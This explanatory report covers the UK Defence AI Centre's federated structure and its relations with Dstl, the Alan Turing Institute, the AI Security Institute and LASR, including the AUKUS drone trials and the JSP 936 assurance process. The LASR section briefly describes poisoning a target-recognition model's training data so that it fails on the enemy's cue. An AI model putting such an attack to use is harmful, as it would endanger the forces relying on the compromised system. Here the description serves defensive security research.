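# The UK Defence AI Centre's relations with Dstl, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Security Institute

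## The Defence AI Centre and the bodies around it

The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre (Defence AI Centre, or DAIC) is a unit of the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) that began work in 2022. Its job is to promote AI across British defence, help the rest of the department use it, and run some AI projects itself. The MOD already had a science laboratory, Dstl, with its own AI researchers. Outside the department, the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, already had a defence and security programme. In 2023 the government added what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI), which studies serious risks from the most advanced models. The DAIC is a slightly unusual kind of organisation, which does much to explain how these bodies divided research, adoption, safety testing and coordination.

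### From announcement to opening

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) began as a brief mention in a speech on defence spending. In *PM statement to the House on the Integrated Review*, Johnson (2020) told MPs on 19 November 2020 that defence spending would rise by £24.1 billion over four years. The rise was the first result of the Integrated Review, the government's review of foreign, defence and security policy. The money would pay for, among other things, "a new centre dedicated to Artificial Intelligence". Officials called it a new "agency" in that day's press notice, the UK Government's *PM to announce largest military investment in 30 years*. The DAIC never became an agency, as Dstl is. Agencies in British government normally have their own chief executive, staff and accounts.

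The full review, the UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age*, followed in March 2021. It promised a defence AI strategy and investment in a new centre to speed up adoption, but did not name the centre. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre dates its establishment to this review. Its name varied at first. Strategic Command, the military command that ran shared services such as IT, wrote of an AI "centre of excellence" in *The Defence Command Paper sets out the future for our Armed Forces*. By May 2021, the Ministry of Defence's *Digital Strategy for Defence* had used both "Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre" and "AI Delivery Centre".

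The centre also opened later than its sponsors had hoped. General Sir Patrick Sanders, who led Strategic Command, said in a 2021 speech that the command would establish the centre that year and publication of an AI strategy would follow in the summer, The Stack reported. Both slipped into 2022. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), published on 15 June, reported that the DAIC had reached "initial operating capability" in April, the military term for a unit that can start work but is not yet complete. Defence Digital's *The Defence AI Centre* publicly announced the centre in July and introduced Air Commodore David Rowland as its chief.

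### What "federated" means

The DAIC describes itself as a federated organisation. In practice, three existing parts of the MOD supplied its core team:

- Defence Digital, which ran the department's IT and sat inside Strategic Command. Its contribution came through the Digital Foundry, a grouping of software and data teams.
- The Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment & Support (DE&S), the agency that buys and maintains military equipment. The group explored new kinds of equipment before the MOD committed to them.
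- Dstl's cyber and information systems division.

Different organisations in the MOD were responsible for researching AI systems, buying them and getting them working on the department's networks. Putting people from all of these organisations in one team was a way to stop projects failing when they passed from one organisation to the next.

The leading posts followed the same pattern. Rowland was chief, but DE&S provided the head of the headquarters and strategy team. Hugh Woodward took up that post in April 2023, according to DE&S's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre*. The MOD said in a procurement notice, reposted by the tender-tracking site Stotles, that Dstl led DAIC-X, the centre's experimentation hub, and that Defence Digital and DE&S led DAIC Ops, which moved AI systems into operational use.

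Judging from its structure, the DAIC was probably closer to a joint team than to an employer, with most people in the core team still belonging to the organisations that had sent them. The DAIC planned one group with a wider intake, an industry and academia team that would mix government staff with people on loan from private firms.

Neither the DAIC's web page nor the launch announcement gives a budget or headcount. Find Tender's *AI Technical Support & Data Science L1-5* records a £17.5 million MOD award in December 2025 for technical support to the DAIC's development programmes. The MOD received 49 tenders, and the winners included Capgemini and Deloitte. The award shows that the centre's programmes could draw on a fair amount of outside help, but it is only one procurement and a poor guide to the DAIC's annual spending.

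Under the Ministry of Defence's digital strategy, the chief information officer answered for Defence Digital to the commander of Strategic Command, and for digital matters across the whole ministry to its top civil servant. Dstl and DE&S had their own chief executives and sat outside Strategic Command, so the DAIC's three contributors had different reporting lines. Defence Digital described the DAIC's leadership as a collaboration between the three, but did not explain who would decide if they disagreed.

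Federation let the MOD open the centre with specialists it already employed, without the years of work that a new agency tends to need. However, it gave the chief limited control over his own resources and left the centre dependent on the stability of its parent organisations. Those organisations changed in July 2025, when, according to techUK's *MOD launches UK Defence Innovation and StratCom renamed* (2025), the department moved DE&S's Future Capability Innovation team into a new body, UK Defence Innovation, and renamed Strategic Command.

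### Champion, enable, innovate

The DAIC sums up its work in three verbs, which are so broad that each is clearer with an example of something the centre did.

"Champion" means persuading people inside and outside defence that AI is worth their time. Much of this happened at events. Paul Lincoln, then the MOD's second permanent secretary (its second most senior civil servant), gave evidence in March 2024 for the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2024). He said that the DAIC was in contact with about 500 companies and ran an annual AI Fest, the most recent of which had drawn 1,000 delegates from 20 or 30 countries. The aim was to reach firms that had never sold to the military. Lincoln said that the code in a self-driving car is very similar to what an autonomous military vehicle would need. He also said that the festival was in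 its fifth year, which makes it older than the DAIC, so the centre had taken over some of its championing from people who were already doing it.

"Enable" means giving other teams shared tools and advice so that they don't each have to start from nothing. The 2022 strategy committed the DAIC to a handbook for people building or buying AI, a technical strategy with common standards, and a "playbook" of promising uses. The Defence AI Playbook came out in 2024. Lincoln told the committee that its examples included predicting when spare parts will fail, searching large collections of documents, spotting objects in satellite images, and carrying supplies over the last mile to troops. A catalogue like this is useful to an officer who has a problem and doesn't know that AI might solve it. The handbook and the common services are more useful to a team that already has a project and needs data or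 computing power.

"Innovate" means running projects. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre's news list includes a hackathon with robot dogs, an experiment on whether such robots can find hidden explosives, and AI trials under AUKUS, the security partnership with Australia and the United States. At a "Show and Tell" in May 2022, teams from across the DAIC presented work on uncrewed ground vehicles and on drones that navigate more covertly towards a target. It is hard to tell how much of this was the centre's own work, since the same list includes an agreement between Dstl and Google Cloud. There may be no clear answer, because the DAIC is a federated body and a Dstl scientist working in DAIC-X was working for both organisations at once.

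### No single owner

The 2022 strategy is the basic document on who does what. It says that "there is no single overall owner for AI in Defence" and divides the work as follows.

The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), a team formed in the MOD's head office in 2018, became responsible for policy. It acts for the second permanent secretary and sets the rules on issues such as ethics and acceptable risk. The MOD's detailed rulebook for dependable AI, JSP 936, came later, in November 2024. The DAIC became the "focal point for AI R&D and technical issues". It would organise activity across defence, provide central services, and deliver projects itself where a problem was strategic or involved several parts of the department. The DAU and the DAIC were jointly responsible for keeping AI work across defence coherent.

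The Ministry of Defence left most adoption to the budget holders rather than to either of these bodies. The main budget holders were the front-line commands, the Army, Royal Navy and Royal Air Force organisations that run forces and adopt equipment. Strategic Command had to make the results work together across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and the chief information officer looked after common networks and infrastructure.

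Under this scheme, if the Army wanted software to predict when its vehicles will break down, the Army rather than the DAIC would choose the product and pay for it. The DAU's policies would govern its use, and the DAIC would supply standards, advice and perhaps a shared platform. If all three services wanted much the same software, the DAIC would have a case for building it once for all of them.

The Army took up the invitation to act for itself. Every command had six months to respond formally to the strategy, and in October 2023 the Army published its own approach to AI, which set a target of being "AI-ready" by April 2024 and included plans for an Army AI Centre (British Army, 2023). A service with its own centre needs the Defence AI Centre less, although it may also be a better customer for it.

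Ministers and officials thought it sensible for AI to have no owner. James Cartlidge, the procurement minister, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that AI was like computers in being used everywhere, in helicopter maintenance as much as in weapons. Lincoln called the arrangement "hub-and-spoke", with policy and standards at the centre and delivery at the edges. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, the deputy commander of Strategic Command, described the trade-off. He said soldiers need programmers beside them to build anything useful, and if left to themselves will move quickly and buy their own tools, but the MOD does not want to pay for the same cloud computing many times over.

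This is a good argument for letting the commands deliver, but a weaker one for splitting the centre in two. Policy and technical matters are hard to separate, because a question such as how reliable a target-recognition system must be is both. The two remits had already begun to overlap by 2024, when Lincoln told the committee that the DAU was responsible for "championing, integrating and delivering coherence", although championing was supposedly the first of the DAIC's three functions.

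"Focal point" for research was also a loose phrase, because under the same strategy Dstl led the research that was further from use, and the DAIC's role was to help move good ideas from that research towards users.

### The laboratory and the two institutes

Dstl, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is the MOD's own science organisation and one of the DAIC's parent bodies. It dates from 2001, when the government part-privatised its predecessor, the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency. It is far larger than the DAIC and has work of its own. According to Dstl's *From bomb‑proof pants to laser weapons*, it employs about 4,800 people, mostly at Porton Down in Wiltshire and Portsdown Hill in Hampshire, and AI is one of more than 20 fields it covers, along with chemical and biological defence.

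The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015 by a group of universities and a public research council, is an independent charity outside the MOD. It has no parent department of the kind Dstl has, though it relies heavily on public research money. Most of its work is civilian. Its closest formal tie to the MOD's AI work is ARC-D, a research centre it launched with Dstl in July 2022 with funding from the MOD's chief scientific adviser, as Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* sets out.

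AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not the MOD. Ministers launched it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It studies serious risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, whoever builds them. The 2022 defence strategy gave it no role because it did not yet exist.

| Body | Start | Parent | Main purpose | Inside the MOD? |
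|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIC | 2022 | MOD, through three contributing organisations | Promote and support AI in defence, run some projects | Yes |
| DAU | 2018 | MOD head office | AI policy and strategy | Yes |
| Dstl | 2001 | MOD | Defence science and technology | Yes |
| Alan Turing Institute | 2015 | None (independent charity) | National research in data science and AI | No |
| AISI | 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Study of serious risks from advanced AI | No |

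## How AI research was divided between the centre, Dstl and the Alan Turing Institute

AI research for British defence usually started with Dstl's scientists or with academics working alongside them. The plan was for DAIC-X, the Defence AI Centre's experimentation hub, to turn promising ideas into early versions that soldiers or office staff could try. DAIC Operations (DAIC Ops) would then put the ones that worked onto the MOD's systems, and a front-line command would adopt them. In practice, Dstl was involved in nearly every step, and it is hard to find research that belonged to the DAIC and not to Dstl.

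### From Dstl's researchers to the user

Dstl's AI Lab links the AI work in the organisation's programmes. *AI and data science*, a guide to Dstl's work in the field, does not mention the Lab by name, but it describes a "flagship" AI programme with much the same role. The programme does research that only defence needs and builds networks of specialists across Dstl's other fields, such as sensing and robotics.

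Dstl could take research a long way towards use without the DAIC. In a 2021 NATO exercise, before the centre opened, Royal Navy crews on a destroyer and a frigate tried Dstl software designed to detect supersonic missiles earlier and recommend a response. Dstl and its suppliers had taken almost ten years to reach that trial, which helps explain why the MOD wanted a faster way to get research into use.

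The most detailed account of that route is Crown Commercial Service's *Defence AI Centre Agile Delivery Partner*, a February 2023 notice inviting firms to build software for both DAIC-X and DAIC Ops. DAIC-X dates from 2021, before the centre formally started. Under Dstl, its job was to take a military or office problem, build a "concept" (an early version of an AI tool) and experiment with it quickly. DAIC Ops, under Defence Digital and DE&S, then had to fit the tools into operational systems and make them work for more people.

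DAIC-X had three teams of three people. DAIC Ops had twelve people, six of whom deployed machine-learning models and kept them running. The contractor would supply most of the additional staff, and Dstl expected to split its work evenly between DAIC-X and DAIC Ops. The contract allowed for up to £25 million of work over two financial years and could grow to £45 million, but Dstl did not commit to spending the full amount. The first task had a budget of £1.2 million.

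The contractor would work on a tool from the first research into users' needs through to live use. This was a sensible way to avoid the common problem of a working prototype that nobody can run after its builders leave. The MOD also owned the intellectual property from earlier concepts, so a new firm could continue developing them. But Dstl was the buyer for all of this, so even a programmer working for DAIC Ops, which Dstl did not lead, would have had Dstl as the customer.

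It is much less clear how many concepts reached live use. One bidder asked for a list of products already in development or in service, and was told only that the winner might have to support "current DAIC concepts".

### The AUKUS trials

One project can be followed over several years through a set of AUKUS trials. Britain, Australia and the United States wanted drones from different nations to find and track military targets together, using AI models that they could share.

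The first AUKUS AI and autonomy trial took place on Salisbury Plain in April 2023, with more than 70 people taking part. According to the Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), the teams developed joint machine-learning models and flew them on British and Australian drones. The vehicles on the ground included a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc. The teams then added new targets, retrained the models while the drones were in the air, and passed the updated models between the three countries. Fast retraining matters because an enemy can use a vehicle that the model was not trained to recognise, and a model that has to go back to a laboratory for a month is of little use in the field.

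Dstl organised the trial, with the British firms Blue Bear and Frazer-Nash Consultancy as suppliers. The DAIC was listed as a participant, but the Ministry of Defence did not say what the centre did, how much the trial cost or whose budget paid for it. The ministry also published no figures for how often the models identified a vehicle correctly, so an outsider can tell that retraining in flight worked but not how well.

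In December 2023 the three defence ministers announced that they intended to bring the technology into national programmes in 2024. More trials followed. Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials* dates the next large trial to February and March 2024, during an American exercise called Project Convergence. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a human operator used them to locate, disable and destroy targets on the ground.

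According to Dstl's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*, the DAIC's head, Commodore Rachel Singleton, was the UK lead for the AUKUS working group on AI and autonomy. Dstl sent experts and worked with five firms, including Deloitte and Cambridge Consultants. So the DAIC represented Britain in the partnership, while Dstl supplied most of the technical work. Dstl reported "significant improvements" since 2023 but gave no figures, and expected the technology to go onto national platforms "once proven".

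The system does not seem to have entered service with British forces, as there is no public evidence of it more than three years after the first trial. The Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements* describes an exercise in July 2025 in which the partners used the technology against a mock amphibious landing, with simulated strikes. In March 2026 they returned to Salisbury Plain for the Army Warfighting Experiment, an annual test of new equipment, which focused that year on drone swarms, according to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026). When asked about the project's scope in June 2026, the defence minister Luke Pollard still described it as joint development and integration (Pollard, 2026, in *AUKUS*).

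A separate AUKUS project on finding submarines may have come closer to use than the work on drone swarms. Dstl (2023) announced that British algorithms had processed data aboard American maritime patrol aircraft by December 2023. In July 2025 the partners put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft. This software goes into existing aircraft whose crews already do the job by hand, while a swarm needs new drones, new ways of commanding them and probably new rules. The difference in pace may therefore have little to do with how the MOD organised its research.

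The robot dogs followed a similar path on a smaller scale. The DAIC hosted a three-day hackathon with DE&S and an industry association, at which 40 programmers in five teams tried to get the dogs to do bomb-disposal work. Army specialists helped to judge the results, according to DE&S's *Can robot dogs programmed with AI find hidden explosive devices?*. In a more serious trial run by Dstl, described in ASDNews' *New Robots Lead the Way in Bomb Disposal Innovation* (2025), robots opened doors, climbed stairs, identified threats with their sensors and defused bombs. It is not clear that this owed anything to the hackathon. The operators' comments went into the next phase of Dstl's development work, according to UK Defence Journal's *Robotic dogs uses lasers to help detect and defuse bombs*, so these robots, too, were not yet in service.

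### Google Cloud, Microsoft and the "focal point"

The DAIC was also meant to benefit from agreements that Dstl signed with technology companies. In June 2023 Dstl signed a memorandum of understanding with Google Cloud. It covered Dstl's access to Google's AI tools and staff, training, a wider choice of suppliers, civilian technology that defence might reuse, and advice on running an AI research environment. Nearly all of this was for Dstl itself, but its chief executive mentioned the DAIC in a statement presenting the deal as an opportunity for defence as a whole.

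That November, Dstl and Google Cloud ran a two-day hackathon for the DAIC, where more than 200 people built prototypes with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The 20 teams included Dstl scientists and people from all three services, and the head of the DAIC was one of the judges. The winning ideas included scanning for cyber threats and analysing images to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The organisers put these ideas forward for MOD funding, so they were still at a fairly early stage. Google Cloud later won a £400 million contract for a "sovereign" cloud, which it advertises on its training page for Dstl, but nothing public shows that the 2023 memorandum led to the contract.

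The DAIC had a larger part in the Microsoft agreement, also from November 2023. Dstl's *New capability agreement with Microsoft* (2023) states that Microsoft would help Dstl and the DAIC with training and give them early sight of its software plans. In return, they would share their playbook of AI concepts so that the three could choose joint projects. The agreement was not a contract, so it did not oblige anyone to pay for or deliver anything.

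Dstl signed, probably because it was an established agency with a chief executive and a purchasing operation, while the DAIC was a joint team with neither. Dstl was also where a company would find the scientists.

The 2022 strategy made the DAIC the focal point for AI research and development, but the centre had little of what a research organisation normally has. Its science and technology expertise came from Dstl's robotics and AI teams, according to Dstl's *Autonomy programme*. Dstl also placed the contract for building concepts, and the MOD's chief scientific adviser funded the new academic research centre, ARC-D.

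The DAIC had no laboratory of its own, but it could still be a useful focal point if it decided which research got money or if people brought their results to it. There is little public sign that it made many of the funding decisions. It had some success as a meeting place, since its head led for Britain in the AUKUS group and its playbook gave companies a list of problems to work on.

For the most part, Dstl staff did the research under both Dstl's name and the DAIC's. This avoided duplication but made it hard to judge what the DAIC itself had added to Dstl's work. AI Fest is a small example. The MOD's Paul Lincoln told MPs that the DAIC ran the festival, while Dstl lists it among its own events, and both accounts may be right.

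### ARC-D, inside the centre or beside it

Dstl turned to the Alan Turing Institute for research that was further from practical use. In July 2022 the two launched the Defence Centre for AI Research, which Dstl almost immediately renamed the AI Research Centre for Defence, or ARC-D. The Turing, based in London, was meant to bring in researchers from universities around the country.

ARC-D's research themes were problems that commercial AI companies had less reason to solve for the armed forces:

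- Training models on very little data. Photographs of an enemy's newest vehicle may be scarce, and the AUKUS teams faced a version of this problem when they added targets in flight.
- Using AI in wargames, the simulated conflicts in which officers test plans.
- Understanding the limits of AI models, so that a commander knows when not to rely on one.
- Managing many sensors at once.
- Human-centred AI, meaning systems designed around the people who use them.
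- Ethics.

Dstl expected ARC-D to create at least five to eight academic posts from September 2022, and expected many of the results to be useful outside defence. Little has appeared publicly under ARC-D's name since then, and it is unclear how many of the posts it filled or whether any of its research reached DAIC-X. This gap matters because ARC-D was the clearest attempt to connect university research to the DAIC's work.

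Accounts differ on whether ARC-D was part of the DAIC. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* reported that it would "sit within" the DAIC, while UKAuthority reported that Dstl had formed it to "align with" the DAIC. Dstl announced ARC-D "as part of" both the new AI strategy and the DAIC, which could support either account. ARC-D's money came from the chief scientific adviser and its academic partner was the Turing, so it seems better described as working alongside the DAIC than as part of it. Even if ARC-D was formally inside the DAIC, there is no sign that the DAIC's chief controlled its budget.

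### The Turing's defence programme

ARC-D was part of a broader defence and national security programme at the Turing. According to the Alan Turing Institute, the programme employs researchers, engineers who turn research into tools that government can deploy, and specialists in policy and governance. Dstl is a strategic partner, and its relationship with the Turing is older than the DAIC. In 2020 the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo became Dstl Ethics Fellow at the Turing and began a two-year project on ethics, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Turing appoints Dstl Ethics Fellow Mariarosaria Taddeo* (2020).

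A more recent project, AiTASHA, aims to build AI that helps intelligence analysts find threats in large amounts of uncertain data and can explain its results. It came out of a week-long workshop of about 60 academics, government scientists and defence staff, Pathfinder International (2026) reported. The project has £1.25 million over two years. The money comes through Dstl's partnership with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the public funder of university research in those subjects, according to Dstl's *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*. The DAIC has no stated role in the project.

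The DAIC's most direct known tie to the Turing is quite weak. In April 2026 the Turing set up a research centre called AI for Data-Driven Advantage (AIDA) to work on responsible and effective AI for defence. That July, the Alan Turing Institute (2026) advertised for a deputy lead whose research had informed policy at bodies such as the MOD, the front-line commands, the DAIC and NATO. The DAIC was therefore part of the audience for the research, but the advertisement does not show that it paid for any. The deputy lead would also have to propose projects and help make AIDA financially sustainable, so its defence funding was not guaranteed.

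### Pressure to put defence first

The Turing was already narrowing its work when ministers pushed the whole institute towards defence. Jean Innes, its chief executive, said in March 2025 that it needed to focus more on a small number of problems. The change was painful, and 93 staff had signed a letter at the end of 2024 expressing a lack of confidence in the leadership, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025). In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the institute to put defence first. Employees alleged that he had threatened to withdraw its funding if it did not.

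The institute's leaders agreed on 15 August to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, meaning technology that Britain can control. Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025) reported that Innes and the chair, Douglas Gurr, called this a duty "at this time of national need". Less than three weeks later, Innes announced that she was leaving.

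Critics thought the minister was wasting much of the value of a national institute. In *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*, one employee who had consulted colleagues told Packer that a single focus was "too narrow" because AI is useful for so many national priorities. The science department replied that the Turing was independent but relied heavily on public money, so it was fair for government to have some say. That is a reasonable position for a funder, but it does not answer the critics' point. Defence itself gains from broad research, as Dstl implied when it expected ARC-D's results to be useful to civilians and partnered with Google to find civilian tools it could reuse.

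The institute's new programme in October 2025 had three areas rather than a single focus: defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health (Horton, 2025, *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*). The institute also commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former RAF air commodore, to advise the board on how it could best support the government's defence and intelligence plans, according to UKTN's *Alan Turing Institute appoints RAF officer amid defence rebrand* (2025).

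UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the Turing's main public funder and the body that includes EPSRC, published a review in April 2026 that praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". In UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, the panel recommended a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core, and a return to outside scientific scrutiny. UKRI said it would help the Turing draw up a plan by September, which independent assessors would then examine. The institute's funding was at stake. It had secured £100 million over five years in 2024, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*.

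George Williamson took over as chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute in May 2026, and by July the board was looking for a new chair. Defence had become more prominent, but an October job advert in the institute's *Vacancy Search Results* still listed environment and sustainability among its mission areas, alongside defence and fundamental AI research. The advert no longer listed health, which had been one of the three areas a year earlier.

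The publicly visible pressure for this came from the science department and UKRI, not the MOD. Defence stood to gain a larger research partner, but another department controlled that partner's core funding and performance targets. Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* reported on 30 November 2026 that reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money and thought the institute was on the right track.

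## Who tests and assures AI: the AI Security Institute, Dstl and the centre

Before a command can use an AI system built by Dstl or a company, somebody has to decide whether that system is dependable enough for its intended use. AISI is the government's best-known tester of AI, but ministers created it to study what frontier AI could do in the wrong hands or by itself, not to provide this kind of defence assurance.

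### Dangerous models and undependable systems

AISI's research on viruses is a good example of its work. It found that people without expert training were almost five times more likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus from scratch if they had AI models as well as the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. AISI tested this ability in a real laboratory. The research concerns the risk from anyone with access to a chatbot, not how the armed forces use AI.

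The AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees by May 2026, drawn from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It also tracks how quickly dangerous abilities spread. In 2026 it compared the cyber abilities of closed models with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

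By contrast, the Dstl software that Royal Navy crews tried in 2021 for spotting supersonic missiles could not help anyone make a virus, so AISI would have little reason to look at it. But the Navy would need to know how often the software misses a missile or raises a false alarm, and whether a tired crew would notice a bad recommendation. Assurance means gathering evidence on points like these and building it into an argument about how far to trust the system. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) warns that without assurance the forces may use a system before it is safe, or so late that they miss its benefits.

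A model that does well on one kind of test can do badly on the other. A chatbot that refuses to help with weapons may still misread an intelligence report. The armed forces might also want an ability that AISI treats as a danger, such as finding weaknesses in an enemy's computer network.

### AISI's new name and its partnership with Dstl

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI), a change that brought it closer to defence. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on AI risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse of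 AI. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had always had (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In the same statement, he said that AISI would test models from any country, open or closed, and that the government was still concerned that models themselves could become a threat. His claim of continuity is fair for the main research topics, but less so for the institute's partners and public image.

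He named as partners Dstl, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the national security community, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security. Dstl was to help assess the risks of frontier AI. Neither the announcement nor the statement to Parliament mentioned the DAIC, probably because Dstl has specialists in chemical and biological defence, who can judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work. The DAIC's main job was to get AI into use, so it had less to offer on that question.

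The Dstl partnership has since published no joint evaluation or paper. That is weak evidence of inactivity, because the AI Security Institute says its work is too sensitive for it to publish the full scope of its methods and research aims. Both bodies would probably withhold a study of whether a chatbot can help someone make a nerve agent, for example.

There is also no public sign of direct work between AISI and the DAIC. The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre names Dstl and the Defence and Security Accelerator, an MOD body that funded outside inventors, among the organisations it works with, but not AISI. The two may still have worked together privately, and Dstl, which led DAIC-X, was well placed to pass AISI's findings to the centre.

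AISI's most visible security partner is the NCSC. In October 2026 the two were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which carry out complex tasks with little supervision, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In July 2026 the government had broken up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The move brought AISI closer to the prime minister but left it outside the MOD.

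### What LASR adds

Dstl, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute were founding partners of LASR, a public-private partnership that ministers launched at a NATO cyber conference in November 2024. Much of its work concerns protecting AI systems from attack. Plexal, an innovation company and also a founding partner, defines AI security as defending models and the systems around them against adversaries who might steal data, disrupt operations or damage equipment. For example, an enemy could slip misleading pictures into the data used to train a target-recognition model. The model might then pass ordinary tests and still fail when the enemy wanted it to.

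Sims's *Government signposts all-new Laboratory for AI Security Research* reports that LASR began with £8.22 million from central government and an invitation to industry to add more. The government funding was modest for ten founding partners.

The Laboratory for AI Security Research's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes what the partners outside government do:

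- The Alan Turing Institute does research towards LASR's national security aims and runs research programmes with other universities in Britain and allied countries.
- The University of Oxford brings together five departments and a centre on national cyber security. Its subjects include weaknesses in AI supply chains, and it trains new researchers.
- Queen's University Belfast works with companies to develop and demonstrate security technology that uses AI.
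- Plexal handles relations with industry, from start-ups and investors to large firms.

LASR's six government founders were the Foreign Office, the science department, the intelligence agency GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl and AISI. LASR describes their contribution only collectively, as working with companies to turn research into tools with both civilian and military uses. The individual roles of Dstl and AISI are not public. Both are missing from a later list of partners in The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)*, but that list is explicitly incomplete, so their absence does not show that they had left. The DAIC was not among the founders. It would still have good reason to follow LASR's research, since front-line commands have little use for AI systems that an enemy can fool.

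### How defence checks its own systems

The MOD set out five ethical principles for AI in 2022, and in November 2024 turned them into more detailed rules in JSP 936. Under these rules, defence organisations are to adapt their existing risk management instead of building a separate system for AI. Each organisation also had to nominate a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who is accountable for how it adopts and governs AI.

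Seventeen organisations have done so, including the Army, Royal Navy, Royal Air Force, Dstl, DE&S, the MOD's head office, the MOD Police and Sheffield Forgemasters, a steel company. The DAIC is not on the list, probably because most of its people belonged to organisations that are.

Suppose the Army wants software to pick out enemy vehicles in drone footage. The team buying it would collect evidence about it, such as test results and the gaps in the training data. Dstl publishes a short guide, one of its "Biscuit Books", on how to assure AI and autonomous systems. The DAIC develops central guidance and assurance frameworks, which organisations can adapt to their needs, and connects staff doing similar work across defence. The MOD also has a toolkit for assessing ethical risks alongside more familiar ones such as safety and cost.

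The person in the Army responsible for the risk would use this evidence to decide whether to go ahead. Most decisions stay at that local level. More serious risks are referred higher up, and a novel or contentious system may need a minister's approval.

The Army's Responsible AI Senior Officer makes sure that the Army has the rules, training and experts to check the software, and submits a yearly statement backed by evidence that auditors can examine. The Ministry of Defence says these officers do not act as "developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". A good statement is therefore evidence that the Army has a sensible process, but only indirect evidence that any particular system works.

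The commands know best how their people will use a system, which supports leaving these decisions to them. But they also want the system, often urgently, which gives them a reason to accept weak evidence. Dstl can give them a second opinion, though a less independent one when its own scientists built the software. The MOD has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021, with members from universities, industry and civil society, some of them critics. The panel, which had met ten times by October 2025, advises on policy and discusses real cases but does not certify systems.

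### What the first yearly statements showed

The MOD summarised the officers' first round of statements in October 2025 and judged its use of responsible AI to be at a "formative stage". Every statement raised the need for skilled people, and the biggest problem overall was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. More than half the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A few had their own AI centres. A minority were not yet using AI and planned to adopt the DAIC's guidance when they started.

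The organisations were still working out how to turn general policy into instructions for particular uses, and they wanted more consistent contract terms. The MOD warned that organisations without enough expertise could duplicate each other's work and struggle to tell good products from bad. The DAIC and the DAU promised to help by setting up forums where the officers could compare their experience of suppliers.

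Despite these gaps, the MOD concluded that the level of governance matched the level of AI activity. Outsiders cannot check this, because the ministry gave no figures for how many AI systems it had, how many it had assessed or how many it had rejected. The shortage of experts also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion, because a team without them can fill in an assurance framework but may not notice that the evidence is poor.

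Oversight of everyday office use seems to be looser still. The MOD does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to Thomas (2026) in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. The ministry would therefore find it hard to say how much its policy work depends on AI. However, registering every chatbot use centrally would take a lot of work for little benefit, and a mistake in a draft policy is less dangerous than one in targeting.

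Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain puts military AI into practice. They argue that rapid investment could otherwise undermine the security it is meant to provide. The MOD can fairly reply that JSP 936 already requires its organisations to produce evidence. The case for openness is harder to answer because almost none of that evidence is public.

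### Who would assess a commercial model?

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation often critical of the AI industry, objected to AISI's turn towards defence as soon as Kyle announced it. Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, took the partnership with Dstl as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She argued that such models have security weaknesses that are hard to patch, and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She feared that AISI would examine the models superficially and give them a "clean chit" before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical systems, insulated from partnerships with industry.

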